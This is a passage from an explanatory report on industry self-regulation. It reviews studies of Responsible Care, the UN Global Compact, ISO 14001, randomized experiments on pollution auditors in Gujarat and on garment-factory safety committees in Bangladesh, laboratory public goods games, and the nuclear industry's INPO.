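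Lenox and Nash's comparison also concerns who joins, which is separate from whether members improve. If an association expels its five dirtiest members, its average improves immediately, but those firms pollute as much as before. A cleaner membership helps customers and neighbors decide which firms to trust, but it reduces pollution only if firms clean up to join or to avoid expulsion.

### Ski resorts

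The US ski industry's Sustainable Slopes program had even less enforcement than Responsible Care. The National Ski Areas Association set it up in 2000 with no specific environmental standards for members, no outside checks and no penalties for poor performance.

Rivera and de Leon (2004), in *Is Greener Whiter?*, compared participating and non-participating ski areas in the western United States, using outsiders' environmental ratings rather than the resorts' own reports. Participants tended to have lower ratings than non-participants. Resorts were more likely to join if they faced closer federal oversight or stronger environmental demands from state agencies, local campaigners and public opinion.

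That first study looked at resorts soon after the program began, before the program had much time to change anything, so the study is better evidence of adverse selection than of harm. Environmental groups compiled the ratings, and a resort that had angered them by expanding onto undeveloped land might have both scored badly and joined the program for that reason.

*Is Greener Whiter Yet?*, a follow-up by Rivera, de Leon and Koerber (2006), examined the program after five years and found no evidence that participants did better than non-participants overall, or in how they managed expansion, pollution and wildlife habitat. Participants scored higher only on conserving natural resources such as water and energy. Resorts had the most to gain from improving in this area even without a program, because using less electricity lowers their bills, whereas giving up a new ski run loses them revenue.

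### Cheap and costly improvements

The United Nations Global Compact has the same weakness on a much larger scale. Member companies promise to follow principles on human rights, labor, the environment and corruption, and to publish regular progress reports. The UN removes companies that don't report, but not those that report and fail to make progress.

Berliner and Prakash (2014), in *"Bluewashing" the Firm?*, used the UN Global Compact to test whether a program can prevent shirking through norms and learning alone. "Bluewashing" means using the UN's blue flag to improve a company's image. They compared the human rights and environmental performance of US members and non-members over roughly the Compact's first decade, using several methods to deal with selection bias. Members did worse than non-members on costly, fundamental aspects of performance and improved only on superficial ones.

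An evaluator using a single score could have missed this. Suppose a company publishes a human rights policy, which earns it 3 points, and moves work to a supplier with a worse safety record, which loses it 2. Its total rises by 1, so the program looks like a modest success even though the workers at the new supplier are worse off.

The finding counts against the view that firms will live up to a code once they have absorbed its values and learned from other members. If they did, some of the costly aspects should have improved too, at least slowly. Members could still have learned how to write better policies. *The United Nations Global Compact*, a separate assessment of the program's rules, similarly concludes that the Compact had not shown it could produce across-the-board improvements beyond what members would have made anyway. The assessment gives a more hopeful view of what a redesigned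 program could do.

Outsiders might still learn something from a firm's membership. Kayser, Toffel and Maxwell (2013) studied when a company can treat a supplier's participation in the Compact as a useful sign that the supplier will be open about its working conditions and environmental impact. Openness is a less demanding test than good conduct, and it suits this program better because reporting is the only promise the UN enforces.

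### An outside audit and a well-known name

ISO 14001, the environmental management standard, has the outside audit that the ski and UN programs lack, and its certificate is widely recognized. By 2010, about 250,000 facilities in 155 countries were certified.

Potoski and Prakash analyzed about 3,700 US facilities and found that joining ISO 14001 improved the facilities' compliance with government regulations. This result and their separate finding on emissions are the most favorable evidence for any voluntary program covered here.

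Most codes set a higher bar than compliance with the law, which is required of firms anyway. Recorded compliance also depends partly on government inspectors, because a violation usually enters the record when an inspector finds it. Suppose a certified plant and an uncertified plant each break the rules ten times. If inspectors visit the certified plant less often, and so find three violations there and five at the other, the certified plant will appear to comply better even though it behaves no differently. This could have happened with Responsible Care, because safety inspectors seem to have planned fewer visits to participating plants. A study of compliance therefore needs to account for how often inspectors visited.

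The audit alone probably doesn't explain the result, since the similar audit that Responsible Care required from 2005 had no discernible effect on emissions.

### Promising to police yourself

Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, asked when a plant that has promised to police itself goes on to do so, which is a more useful question than whether voluntary commitments work on average. Their data cover US industrial plants subject to the Clean Air Act, the main federal law on air pollution, from 1993 to 2003.

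Plants made the promises through the EPA's Audit Policy, under which the agency can waive much of the fine for a company that looks for its own violations, reports them promptly and corrects them. By taking part, a plant signals that it has a system for finding its own violations and means to keep using it. Living up to that signal is harder than sending it once, because the plant has to keep paying for audits and fixing the problems they find.

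Each plant makes its commitment to a regulator, and it covers duties that the law already imposes, so it is not an industry code. But the underlying problem is the same as with Responsible Care, because outsiders can see the promise much more easily than what happens inside the plant afterwards.

Short and Toffel found that plants were more likely to keep their commitments when regulators kept them and their competitors under heavy surveillance, and also when the plants had made the commitments without an explicit threat of sanctions. Plants with a history of poor compliance were significantly less likely to keep their commitments.

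The result on surveillance fits the ten-firm example, in which a penalty deters a firm from shirking only if the chance of detection is high enough. Surveillance of competitors also matters because a manager who wants to keep the promise may worry that rivals will save money by cutting corners, and frequent inspections across the industry make them less likely to do so.

By the same reasoning, an explicit threat should also help. Short and Toffel explain why it may not by looking at motives. A manager who volunteers to self-police may see it as part of running a plant properly. One who does so after a threat may see it only as a way to get the regulator to go away, and that aim is met once the regulator accepts the promise. On this account, pressure when a firm commits can weaken the sense of obligation that would have kept the audits going when nobody was checking.

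Another explanation requires no change in anyone's motives. A threat affects which plants make the promise, while surveillance mostly affects what they do afterwards. Take 100 plants. Without a threat, 25 of them promise to police themselves and 20 keep the promise, a rate of 80%. With a threat, 65 promise, including many that only want to avoid trouble, and 26 keep it. The rate falls to 40%:

20 / 25 = 80%

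26 / 65 = 40%

Promises have become much less reliable, yet six more plants are policing themselves. The share of promises kept should matter to a customer or neighbor deciding whether to believe one plant's promise, but a regulator deciding whether to send threatening letters should care more about the number of plants policing themselves. Short and Toffel's finding concerns follow-through among plants that made the commitment, so it doesn't show that threats reduce self-policing across an industry.

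It also doesn't conflict with the model in which firms voluntarily cut pollution to avoid a tax. In that model, the threat of a tax remains until pollution falls, whereas a threat that ends when a plant makes a promise gives the plant a reason to promise but not to cut pollution.

The study is observational, which limits what it can show. Regulators choose which plants to inspect, and they may watch some plants closely for reasons that also affect whether those plants keep their promises. Plants that received threats probably also differed from those that didn't. Short and Toffel could adjust for a plant's recorded compliance history but not for everything a regulator knew or suspected about it.

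*Coming Clean…and Cleaning Up?* finds that self-policing is associated with better compliance on average, but that the plants with the most room to improve were the least likely to follow through on their commitments. The second result matters most for anyone who hopes to use voluntary commitments on the worst firms. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can draw on firms' wish to do the right thing but can't replace ordinary enforcement. The surveillance that helped plants keep their promises was government enforcement, so a regulator that cut back inspections because firms had promised to police themselves would remove one of the reasons to believe those promises.

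### Adding the studies together

Each of these studies covers one to four programs, so researchers have tried to combine them. Nicole Darnall and Stephen Sides of George Mason University pooled data on more than 30,000 firms. Environmental Protection's *Study* (2008), a trade press report on their work, reports that companies in voluntary environmental programs did worse than those that stayed out. The EPA, the largest sponsor of such programs, had spent $69 million on them the year before, or 1.6% of its budget.

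A sample of 30,000 firms sounds conclusive, but it is an average over programs with very different rules. Suppose 1,000 firms belong to a strict code and cut their pollution by 10 percentage points more than similar non-members. Another 9,000 belong to a weak code and cut theirs by 4 points less than similar non-members. The pooled effect is

(1,000 × 10 − 9,000 × 4) / 10,000 = −2.6 points.

Neither code has an effect of −2.6 points. Someone who read only the average would advise firms and governments to give up on codes, including the one that works. If researchers studied another 9,000 firms under the strict code and found the same 10-point benefit, the average would change to about +3.4 points, although neither code had changed. A pooled average depends on which programs researchers study, and they tend to study those with good data.

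Pooling also mixes different kinds of outcomes. Toxic releases, legal violations and campaigners' ratings of ski resorts all count as environmental performance, but a program may improve one without affecting the others. Pooling mixes good studies with bad ones too. *The Evidence Base for Environmental and Socioeconomic Impacts of "Sustainable" Certification*, a review of schemes that certify goods and services as environmentally friendly, identified 37 relevant studies. Only 14 used methods likely to give credible results, and 6 of those found environmental or socioeconomic benefits. Including the other 23 would have added more noise than information, and possibly selection bias in favor of certification.

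Later reviewers have therefore asked which programs work. *When Are Voluntary Environmental Programs More Effective?* (Flankova, Tashman and colleagues, 2024) combined 103 studies of 23 programs and assessed the quality of each program's governance, meaning the rigor of its internal rules and procedures. It found that governance quality determined whether programs improved participants' environmental performance, and that well-governed programs also improved financial performance. A meta-analysis in the dissertation *Voluntary Regulation of the Environment* likewise found that differences in program design can explain why two decades of studies reached conflicting conclusions.

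This uses pooled data better than a single average does, and it agrees with most of the individual studies. But pooling doesn't remove selection bias that the original studies share, and Lenox and Nash's comparison suggests that this bias may favor strict programs. The number of programs also limits what a review can establish. Flankova and colleagues had 103 studies but only 23 programs, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of strict audits, since programs that have them may also have richer members, a better-known name or a tougher regulator.

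Coglianese and Nash (2016) put more weight on this outside pressure in *Motivating Without Mandates*, their review of voluntary environmental programs. The most effective programs depended on community pressure and the threat of regulation. Even where studies found a statistically detectable effect, it was generally small. They conclude that voluntary programs can at best be a modest supplement to regulation. Differences between programs may therefore reflect both a code's own rules and the pressure around it, but nobody has yet measured the two separately across a large number of codes.

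The table compares the programs by what happens to a firm that breaks its commitment, who checks compliance, and what researchers found. The last row covers promises firms made to a regulator rather than an industry code.

| Program | Penalty | Outside check | Measured result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care, 1990s | Expulsion possible but never used | Optional review of management systems from 1994 | Members cut pollution no faster than non-members |
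| Responsible Care, from 2005 | Certification status shown publicly | Required audit of management systems | No discernible effect on emissions |
| Chemical distributors' code | Expulsion, used | Required third-party audit | Included in the comparison of who joins; effect on conduct not tested there |
| Sustainable Forestry Initiative | Expulsion, used | Optional verification | Included in the comparison of who joins; effect on conduct not tested there |
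| Sustainable Slopes | None | None | Lower ratings at first; after five years, better only on conserving resources |
| ISO 14001 | Loss of certificate | Required outside audit | Better legal compliance and larger emission cuts |
| UN Global Compact | Removal for not reporting | None | Worse on costly aspects, better on superficial ones |
| Self-policing under the EPA's Audit Policy | Ordinary legal penalties | Government inspections | More follow-through under heavy surveillance, less after an explicit threat |

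## Randomized experiments on monitoring and penalties

Well-governed voluntary programs seem to do better than others, but this may be because programs with strict audits and penalties attract firms that would have done well anyway. A randomized experiment avoids this problem because firms are assigned to closer monitoring at random instead of choosing it.

Suppose 60 of 200 plants already plan to cut their pollution. If monitoring is voluntary, 50 of those 60 might sign up, and the monitored group will improve more even if monitoring has no effect. If a researcher instead picks 100 plants at random to monitor, about 30 of the 60 will be in each group. Their planned cuts then lower both groups' pollution by about the same amount, so a large difference between the groups probably comes from the monitoring. The researcher doesn't need to know which plants planned cuts or find an instrumental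 variable. The groups can still differ by chance, but statistical tests allow for that, and it matters less as the number of plants grows.

Randomized experiments on monitoring require someone with the authority to decide how closely each firm is watched. In the two field experiments described here, a state regulator in India and a group of clothing buyers in Bangladesh had that authority. Both enforced existing legal duties, so the experiments are evidence about monitoring and penalties, not about industry codes themselves. Laboratory experiments have looked at whether people will set up penalties for themselves.

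### Who picks the auditor in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of the Indian state of Gujarat ordered plants with high pollution potential to submit an outside audit every year. An auditor visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures the plant's pollution and reports to the state regulator. The plant chooses and pays the auditor, as chemical companies typically do under Responsible Care. This gives auditors a conflict of interest, because they may lose the client if they report truthfully.

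Plants said they paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000. So many auditors were apparently not taking all the measurements, even though the regulator could strip them of their certification for false reports and no plant could keep the same audit firm for more than three years in a row.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system. Their experiment covered 473 plants, mostly textile factories, around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. For 2009 and 2010, they put 233 plants, chosen at random, under new rules:

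- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges returned unannounced to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the engineers'. The least accurate quarter earned 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half earned 52,500.

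The other 240 plants continued to choose and pay their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the engineers also repeated readings at a sample of these plants, without telling the auditors beforehand that they might do so.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particulate matter, an air pollutant that includes soot. They reported 73% as just below the limit, at between 75% and 100% of it. The engineers found only 19% of plants in that range and 59% above the limit. Across all pollutants, auditors reported readings as within the limit 28.8 percentage points more often than the engineers did.

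The new system cut that gap by 23.4 points, leaving

28.8 − 23.4 = 5.4 points.

False reports of compliance therefore fell by about 80%, but auditors under the new rules still reported too many particulate readings just below the limit for all of them to be accurate.

Some of the original gap could have arisen even if auditors reported honestly, because plants knew when the auditor was coming and could run their pollution controls properly that day, whereas the engineers arrived unannounced. But advance notice wouldn't explain why so many readings fell just under the limit. It also doesn't explain the difference between the two groups, because plants under the new rules knew their audit dates too.

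### Less pollution, mostly at the dirtiest plants

About six months after the last audits, the researchers collected their own samples to measure pollution at plants in both groups, whether or not the plants had filed audit reports. Studies of Responsible Care, by contrast, had to rely on companies' own figures.

Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system. A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary from plant to plant. One of the pollutants was biochemical oxygen demand, a measure of how much oxygen wastewater uses up. Its standard deviation was 203 milligrams per liter at plants whose wastewater received no further treatment elsewhere, so the fall would be about 43 milligrams per liter. That is a real improvement, but the average reading at these plants was 191 milligrams per liter and the legal limit was 30.

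Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and air pollution did not change significantly. The size of the overall effect depends on a few extremely dirty plants under the old system. When the researchers capped the highest 1% of readings, the estimate fell from 0.21 to 0.11 standard deviations. They argue that the extreme readings were genuine, because those plants had records of violations and their other samples also had very high readings.

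The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could easily be due to chance. Most of the improvement came from plants that had been far above the limit, perhaps because the regulator penalized extreme pollution more often. When its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, the regulator threatened to close the plant or had its power cut off in over 70% of cases. For readings less than one and a half times the limit, it did so in under 10%.

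The new audits raised the chance of detection for every plant, but only the worst polluters faced a penalty large enough to make them act. If the regulator had been as unwilling to punish as the chemical association was in the 1990s, honest audits might have changed the reports without reducing pollution.

### Why the parts of the package can't be separated

Every plant under the new system got all the changes, so the experiment can't show whether random assignment, central payment, rechecks or accuracy bonuses mattered most. Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test each part separately, and they expected some parts to fail on their own. An auditor who is paid more but not supervised can keep the money and still invent the readings. Rechecks are a weak deterrent if plants can still choose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency still brings in business.

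There are some clues about the effects of individual parts of the new system. Reported pollution at plants under that system fell during the first year, then jumped by 0.26 standard deviations when the accuracy bonuses began. This suggests that the bonuses made auditors more truthful, but it is a before-and-after comparison, and something else may have changed that January. There were also tentative signs that auditors became more accurate at plants under the old system after the engineers had rechecked one of their clients there. Those rechecks did not affect pay, so the auditors may simply have realized they could be caught.

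The researchers tentatively estimated that the new system cost $1,300 per plant, including plants' spending on pollution equipment, and that lower pollution brought benefits worth $7,300. Both figures depend on strong assumptions. The experiment also lasted only two years, and over a longer period the engineers might have begun to collude with the auditors they were checking.

### Buyers as enforcers in Bangladesh

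In 2013 the collapse of Rana Plaza, a building in Bangladesh that housed garment factories, killed 1,134 workers. The government then required factories with at least 50 workers to have a safety committee with equal numbers of workers and managers, but it did little to enforce the rule. Several American retailers had refused to join the Accord, a binding agreement between European buyers and labor unions. Meanwhile, 29 clothing companies and retailers, including Walmart, Gap and Target, had formed the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety and committed to enforcing the committee rule on their suppliers.

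The Alliance had a much stronger penalty than a trade association usually does. If a factory failed to comply with the Alliance's programs, all 29 buyers stopped ordering from it. The Alliance covered 600 to 700 factories and suspended 179 over its lifetime.

Boudreau (2024), in *Multinational Enforcement of Labor Law*, tested the committee program on 84 of these factories, which employed nearly 92,000 people. The Alliance was introducing the program in stages, so Boudreau randomly chose 41 factories to go through it first. The other 43 waited until the study ended. Four factories dropped out, leaving 80 for the analysis.

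Enforcement began with two days of training for two workers and two managers from each committee. Each committee then drew up a schedule of the activities required by law, such as inspecting the factory for hazards. For six months, it had to send the Alliance evidence of each activity within two or three days of completing it, and the Alliance followed up with phone calls and visits. Factories that repeatedly failed to send evidence moved closer to suspension.

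Almost all the factories had a committee at the start, but many did little in practice. After three to four months, 56% of the committees in the program had carried out a risk assessment, compared with 15% of the others. On an index of compliance with the whole rule, factories in the program scored 0.22 standard deviations higher than the others. The gap was about the same three to four months after the close monitoring ended.

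The Alliance's own records overstated the committees' work, showing a completed risk assessment at 13 factories where Boudreau's team found that the committee had not done one. In a few cases managers had done the assessment without the committee, and in a couple the factory had falsified the record. Factories could easily mislead buyers who relied on documents, even when those buyers could withdraw their orders.

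Closer monitoring might also have given factories more reason to lie to the researchers. Boudreau (2024) explains in *Supplement to "Multinational Enforcement of Labor Law"* that misreporting distorts an experiment like this only if it differs between the two groups. Partly for that reason, trained assessors also walked the production floor with a safety checklist.

### Small gains in safety, no visible cost

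Safety improved less than compliance. Factories in the program scored about 0.16 standard deviations higher on an index that combined the floor inspection, progress on building repairs, and what workers and managers knew about safety. For example, workers were somewhat more likely to be wearing protective equipment. By the final visit the gap had halved to about 0.08 and was no longer statistically significant, though the estimate is also consistent with the full effect having lasted.

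Injury records were harder to interpret. Visits to factory clinics fell by 15% to 16%, but only 62 factories had usable clinic records, and the drop was borderline statistically significant. Officially recorded injuries rose slightly, but that could also be due to chance. Boudreau expected that a working committee might make people more willing to report injuries, so the official count could rise even as the factory became safer.

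The program had no visible effect on building repairs, many of which required large investments. No one died at any of the factories during the study, so its results can't show whether safety committees would help prevent another Rana Plaza.

Boudreau found no sign that the committees were costly. Wages, employment and the prices of exported clothes did not change detectably. Labor productivity probably did not fall by more than about 3%. Workers' job satisfaction dipped at first, but the difference had disappeared by the last visit.

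Most of the improvement came from factories where managers already met regularly with workers about production. Compliance rose by 0.36 standard deviations in this better-managed half and by 0.08 in the other. Safety showed a similar difference, but it could be due to chance. The compliance result supports Potoski and Prakash's point that some firms break rules because they lack the ability to follow them, though here two days of training did little to help.

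The experiment probably understates what enforcement by buyers can achieve. The Alliance also supervised the factories in the comparison group, which could lose their orders for failing its other programs. Their managers generally knew that the committee program would reach them too, and some may have prepared for it. So the 0.22 is the effect of closer monitoring at factories that already faced a serious threat, and introducing the monitoring and the threat together could have a larger effect.

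The Alliance paid for part of the research, but it had no right to review or block the paper, and Boudreau registered the planned analysis in advance.

### Will people create penalties for themselves?

A trade association has to persuade firms to accept penalties that they could avoid by not joining. Researchers can't easily run experiments on this problem with real firms. In *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games*, Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl (2009) studied it through a game played in groups of four at a University of Amsterdam laboratory.

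In each round every player received 20 points to keep or put into a common pot. In one version, each point in the pot paid 0.4 points to all four players, including the one who had contributed it. If everybody contributed everything, each player ended up with

0.4 × 80 = 32 points,

compared with 20 if nobody contributed. But a player who kept all 20 points while the other three contributed ended up with

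20 + 0.4 × 60 = 44 points.

The temptation is the same as in the ten-firm example.

Some groups could set up an organization to prevent this. Each player first said whether they were willing to join. The willing players then voted, and the organization formed only if all of them agreed. Its members shared a cost of 2 points and had to contribute their full 20 points. Players who stayed out could contribute as much or as little as they liked.

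An organization of three was already worth forming because each member would get 0.4 × 60 points minus a third of the cost, or about 23.3 points, instead of 20. The fourth player, who contributed nothing, would get 44. Dawson and Segerson's model predicts the same kind of outcome.

The players mostly refused that bargain. When three were willing to join, they went ahead only 23% of the time, compared with 69% when all four were willing. Overall, groups created an organization in 43% of attempts, and 83% of those organizations included all four players. In a second version, where each point in the pot paid 0.65 points to every player, groups created an organization in 61% of attempts, and most again included all four players.

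Over 20 rounds, players with the lower return contributed an average of 10.6 points when they could form an organization and 5.0 when they couldn't. Without that option, their contributions fell from 12.4 points in the first round to 0.7 in the last. Players with the higher return averaged 14.1 points with the option and 12.4 without it, a difference that was not statistically significant.

These averages are better evidence of whether people will create an organization than of whether penalties work, because the main experiment's rules forced members to contribute. In another version, members could withhold contributions but were worse off if they did. Players learned more slowly, but the results were otherwise similar.

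Laboratory experiments, whose players are often students, can show how people respond when everyone knows exactly what cooperation is worth. In these experiments, players were often willing to accept binding rules without a government requiring it, and they objected mainly to exempting others. That may help explain why industry associations, such as the one for chemical manufacturers, made their codes compulsory for every member.

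The percentages don't carry over to firms. Participants earned about €24 on average for two hours, while a chemical company might have to spend millions. Managers answer to owners, who may prefer a profitable agreement with some free riders to no agreement. Firms also differ in size and in how much they pollute, and an association with 190 members would struggle to get a unanimous vote. Above all, the laboratory organization detected every breach automatically, while a real association has to find out who is cheating, usually from auditors or the firms themselves.

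### The same auditors under both systems

The best evidence on whether auditors will report what they find comes from Gujarat, where some audit firms (9 in the first year and 15 in the second) worked under the old and new systems at the same time. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit when it worked under the new rules. Firms reported differently because the new rules changed what they stood to gain or lose, not because honest auditors chose the new system or dishonest ones didn't know how to measure pollution.

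Part of the 18 points could reflect real differences between the plants. Duflo and colleagues checked this by subtracting the engineers' readings from the auditors'. The same audit firms still reported higher pollution under the new rules, but this estimate used fewer readings and was not statistically significant.

The studies of Responsible Care's 2005 certification rule couldn't make any such comparison because they had no data on what the auditors found. The Gujarat experiment doesn't prove that the chemical industry's auditors were lenient, because a large, well-known certification company has more to lose from a scandal than a small firm selling cheap reports to textile plants. Duflo and colleagues accept that reputation can help, but they point out that it did not keep reporting reliable in American markets dominated by a few large firms. In every market they knew of in 2013, the audited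 party hired its own auditor.

A trade association could copy much of the Gujarat system without a regulator's help. It could collect audit fees along with members' dues, assign auditors at random and pay someone else to recheck a fifth of their work. The auditors would need to measure something like emissions, not just review management systems. The association would also have to punish members for bad results, even though those members pay its dues.

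## Codes with a regulator, an insurer or a contract behind them

American nuclear power companies pay for closer scrutiny of themselves than chemical companies do. They fund the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects their plants, grades them and shows the grades to the heads of all the other companies. It is hard to tell how much influence INPO would have on its own, because an insurer that sets premiums and a federal regulator that can close a plant also back it. That makes it weaker evidence that an industry can police itself, though supporters of self-regulation often cite it as proof.

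### Hostages of each other

In March 1979, part of the reactor core melted at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A presidential commission told the industry to set and police its own standards of excellence, and that December the power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Every company that runs a US nuclear plant has belonged to it since.

*Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994), the best-known history, takes its title from the companies' dependence on one another. Another accident at any plant could have ended nuclear power in the United States, so each company's future depended on the worst of the others. Officials told Rees that before 1979 each company had behaved like an "island unto itself". Afterwards they united against what Rees calls a "mutual internal threat, unsafe nuclear utilities". Rees considers the result a surprising success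 and calls it communitarian regulation, in which managers come to agree on what a responsible operator does and hold one another to it.

This is an extreme case of the reputation commons. The shared danger explains why the companies founded INPO, but it doesn't fully explain why each complies, since any one company could still free-ride on the others.

### Inspections, grades and premiums

Members' dues provide most of INPO's budget of about $110 million a year, and members' chief executives sit on its board, according to INPO's own chapter in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (May 2026).

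The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied INPO in 2010 as a possible model for oil companies. An inspection then took five to six weeks, two of them at the plant. A team of about 20 people combined permanent inspectors, industry employees on loan for 18 to 24 months, and staff from other companies who joined for that visit. They watched operators handle simulated emergencies and examined maintenance, training and attitudes to safety. INPO discouraged box-ticking. It also matched industry salaries, so its inspectors could know as much as the people they inspected. These inspections go much further than Responsible Care's checks of management systems.

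INPO has since lightened some of its visits. Large international teams still review each plant, but since 2021 the visits in between have depended on the plant's performance, and the basic team has only four people. INPO also monitors every plant's operating data between visits.

INPO grades each plant from 1, the best, to 5. Its *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007) traces the grades to a 1983 meeting of chief executives and defines a 5 as performance that substantially reduces the margin of safety. Once a year, INPO's president tells the chief executives every plant's grade in a private meeting. An executive whose plant has a 4 must explain it at the meeting. At dinner, INPO congratulates only the plants with a 1, an honor that one former nuclear executive compared to an Academy Award. In 2010, about 40% of plants had a 1, and 10% to 15% had a 3 or 4.

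The public never sees the grades. INPO argues that plant staff will speak frankly only if its reports stay private, and members avoid using them in lawsuits. But if INPO learns that a plant has broken federal rules and the company doesn't report it, INPO must make sure the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) finds out.

The chemical association also relied on executives to shame one another, but INPO bases that pressure on grades given by inspectors rather than by the companies themselves.

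The grades also affect what a company pays for insurance. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which the plant owners own jointly, covers damage to their plants and the cost of interruptions. It charges lower premiums for plants with better INPO grades. It also requires the companies it insures to belong to INPO or show equivalent oversight, and none has ever tried to do without INPO. According to the oil spill commission, the insurer's board would quickly discuss ending coverage for any company that dropped out.

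Expulsion is a much greater threat in the nuclear industry than it was in the chemical industry, because a company that left INPO might be unable to insure a plant worth billions of dollars. INPO had never suspended a member as of 2007, but with a penalty this large, that doesn't mean its enforcement is weak.

### What happened at Peach Bottom

The usual example of INPO's power is Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant partly owned by Philadelphia Electric. The oil spill commission says the case showed the industry that INPO had "a great deal of clout", because several of the company's top executives lost their jobs after INPO criticized them. Austin (1988) of Philadelphia Electric forwarded to the NRC a letter from INPO's president, Zack Pate, that gives a less flattering history.

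In December 1984 INPO's inspectors found that performance at Peach Bottom was declining and told the chief executive. A year later they gave the plant a grade of 5. According to the oil spill commission's report, a 5 triggers a shutdown, but Peach Bottom kept running for more than a year. In late 1986 INPO saw some improvement and raised the grade to 4. On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down because of reports that operators were sleeping on shift.

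Those reports came from six General Electric engineers whom the company had brought in to make its operators more professional. They had first complained to the company's managers, without success. In later interviews, staff described rubber band fights and video games in the control room, and at least one person recalled a time when everyone there was asleep.

INPO correctly identified poor management and warned the company for more than two years. The insurer had been entitled to INPO's reports since November 1984. The NRC also issued warnings, and its chairman met the chief executive privately. The company did not change enough until the NRC used its power to close the plant.

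INPO had more influence after the shutdown. It objected that Philadelphia Electric's recovery plan wouldn't change how headquarters managed its nuclear plants. Pate took the complaint to the board of directors in a letter, which he asked the company to show to the insurer, the plant's other owners and the NRC. By then the company needed the NRC's permission to restart the plant, which must have made INPO's opinion harder to ignore.

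Industry executives give the regulator less credit. A 2010 Claims Journal report attributes INPO's success to the involvement of chief executives and harsh but private peer reviews, rather than to federal authority or costly penalties. Pressure from respected peers may well be enough for most companies in most years, but Peach Bottom is more informative about a company that ignores its peers. INPO was also younger at the time. *Creation of Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO)* (Wallace, 2011) reports that some members challenged it in its first five years, and that it gained authority after senior executives reviewed its work.

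### What the safety record can prove

Plants have improved a lot since INPO began. In the early 1980s, INPO reports, a typical plant produced 63% of the electricity it could have at full power and had six automatic emergency shutdowns a year. By 2007 output was above 91% of what was possible at full power, and most plants had no automatic shutdowns in a year. Workers' radiation doses and accident rates had fallen to about a seventh of their earlier levels. Output is now above 93%, though emergency shutdowns increased in late 2023 and early 2024 after two record-low years.

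To explore how INPO might have contributed, Khan's 1998 thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology linked a computer model of how information flows through the industry to an existing model of a nuclear power company. Camacho (2026), in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, summarizes the results as fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at maximum output. The model makes it plausible that plants improved by learning from each other's mistakes, but it can't measure how much they learned, because the modeler's assumptions determine how fast the simulated plants learn.

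Every operator joined INPO at the start, so there are no non-members to compare with, and researchers can only compare the industry before and after 1979. But regulators also tightened their rules after the accident, operators gained experience, and electricity deregulation later gave some owners more reason to keep their plants running. Any of these changes could account for part of the improvement.

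Researchers could still learn from the grades, for example by comparing plants that narrowly received a 3 with plants that narrowly avoided one to see which improved faster over the next two years. Outsiders can't do this because the grades are secret.

Much of the improvement was also profitable. Jeff Place, an INPO executive, told Camacho that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million. Even without INPO, companies would have wanted fewer shutdowns, although they may not have known how to reduce them.

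Disasters are the main concern, and they are too rare to count year by year. According to Wallace, American plants had run for about 400 reactor-years (one reactor operating for one year) before Three Mile Island without a major accident. They have since run for roughly 4,500 more without another on that scale. If the risk had stayed the same throughout, the chance that a single accident would fall in the first 400 of those 4,900 reactor-years is

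400 / 4,900 ≈ 8%.

So the plants probably did become safer, but the calculation can't show whether INPO, the NRC or experience was responsible.

In one near miss, in 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking boric acid had eaten into the lid of the reactor vessel. INPO blamed shortcomings in the plant's safety culture, and INPO's inspections now examine safety culture closely. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has at times accused both INPO and the NRC of inspecting some plants too leniently, and has questioned whether INPO can be impartial when the industry pays for it.

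### New companies that haven't joined

INPO depends on companies wanting to belong, and some new reactor companies are unsure whether to join. Camacho reported in April 2026 that Natura Resources was the only one of nine companies in a federal pilot program for new reactors to have joined INPO's program for reactor suppliers. Another, Oklo, hoped to join within the year. An adviser to a third, Aalo Atomics, said it was too early to commit because INPO's methods might not suit small reactors and the NRC had not settled its own oversight of them.

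INPO's supplier program is separate from the membership that plant operators hold, so these firms have not broken with the existing system. INPO already had 11 reactor vendors in the program and was in talks with others. But some of the new companies plan to run their own plants, and a serious accident at one of those plants could harm every older member.

The NRC's chair, Ho Nieh, has justified plans for fewer plant inspections partly by citing the industry's strong safety culture. The Center on Global Energy Policy's *The Importance of an Independent Nuclear Safety Regulator* (2026) reports that developments over the past year have challenged the NRC's independence. If INPO works partly because the NRC can step in, a weaker NRC would also weaken INPO. Peach Bottom might have stayed open much longer if the engineers could not have called a regulator.

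Even INPO's admirers doubt that other industries could copy it. James Ellis, a former head of INPO, gave a talk whose title implies that it can't be replicated. Ellis (2015), in *Self-Regulation in the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry*, points out that power companies mostly served separate regions and competed little. They used nearly identical technology and had few secrets to protect, so they risked little by letting another company's engineers into the control room. They had also all been through the same crisis.

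### The European carmakers' pledge

In 1998 the European carmakers' association promised to cut the average carbon dioxide emissions of its members' new cars to 140 grams per kilometer by 2008, about a quarter below the 1995 level. Japanese and Korean carmakers soon made similar promises for 2009. The numerical target made this pledge much easier to check than Responsible Care. National governments collected the data, and the European Commission, the European Union's executive body, reported on progress.

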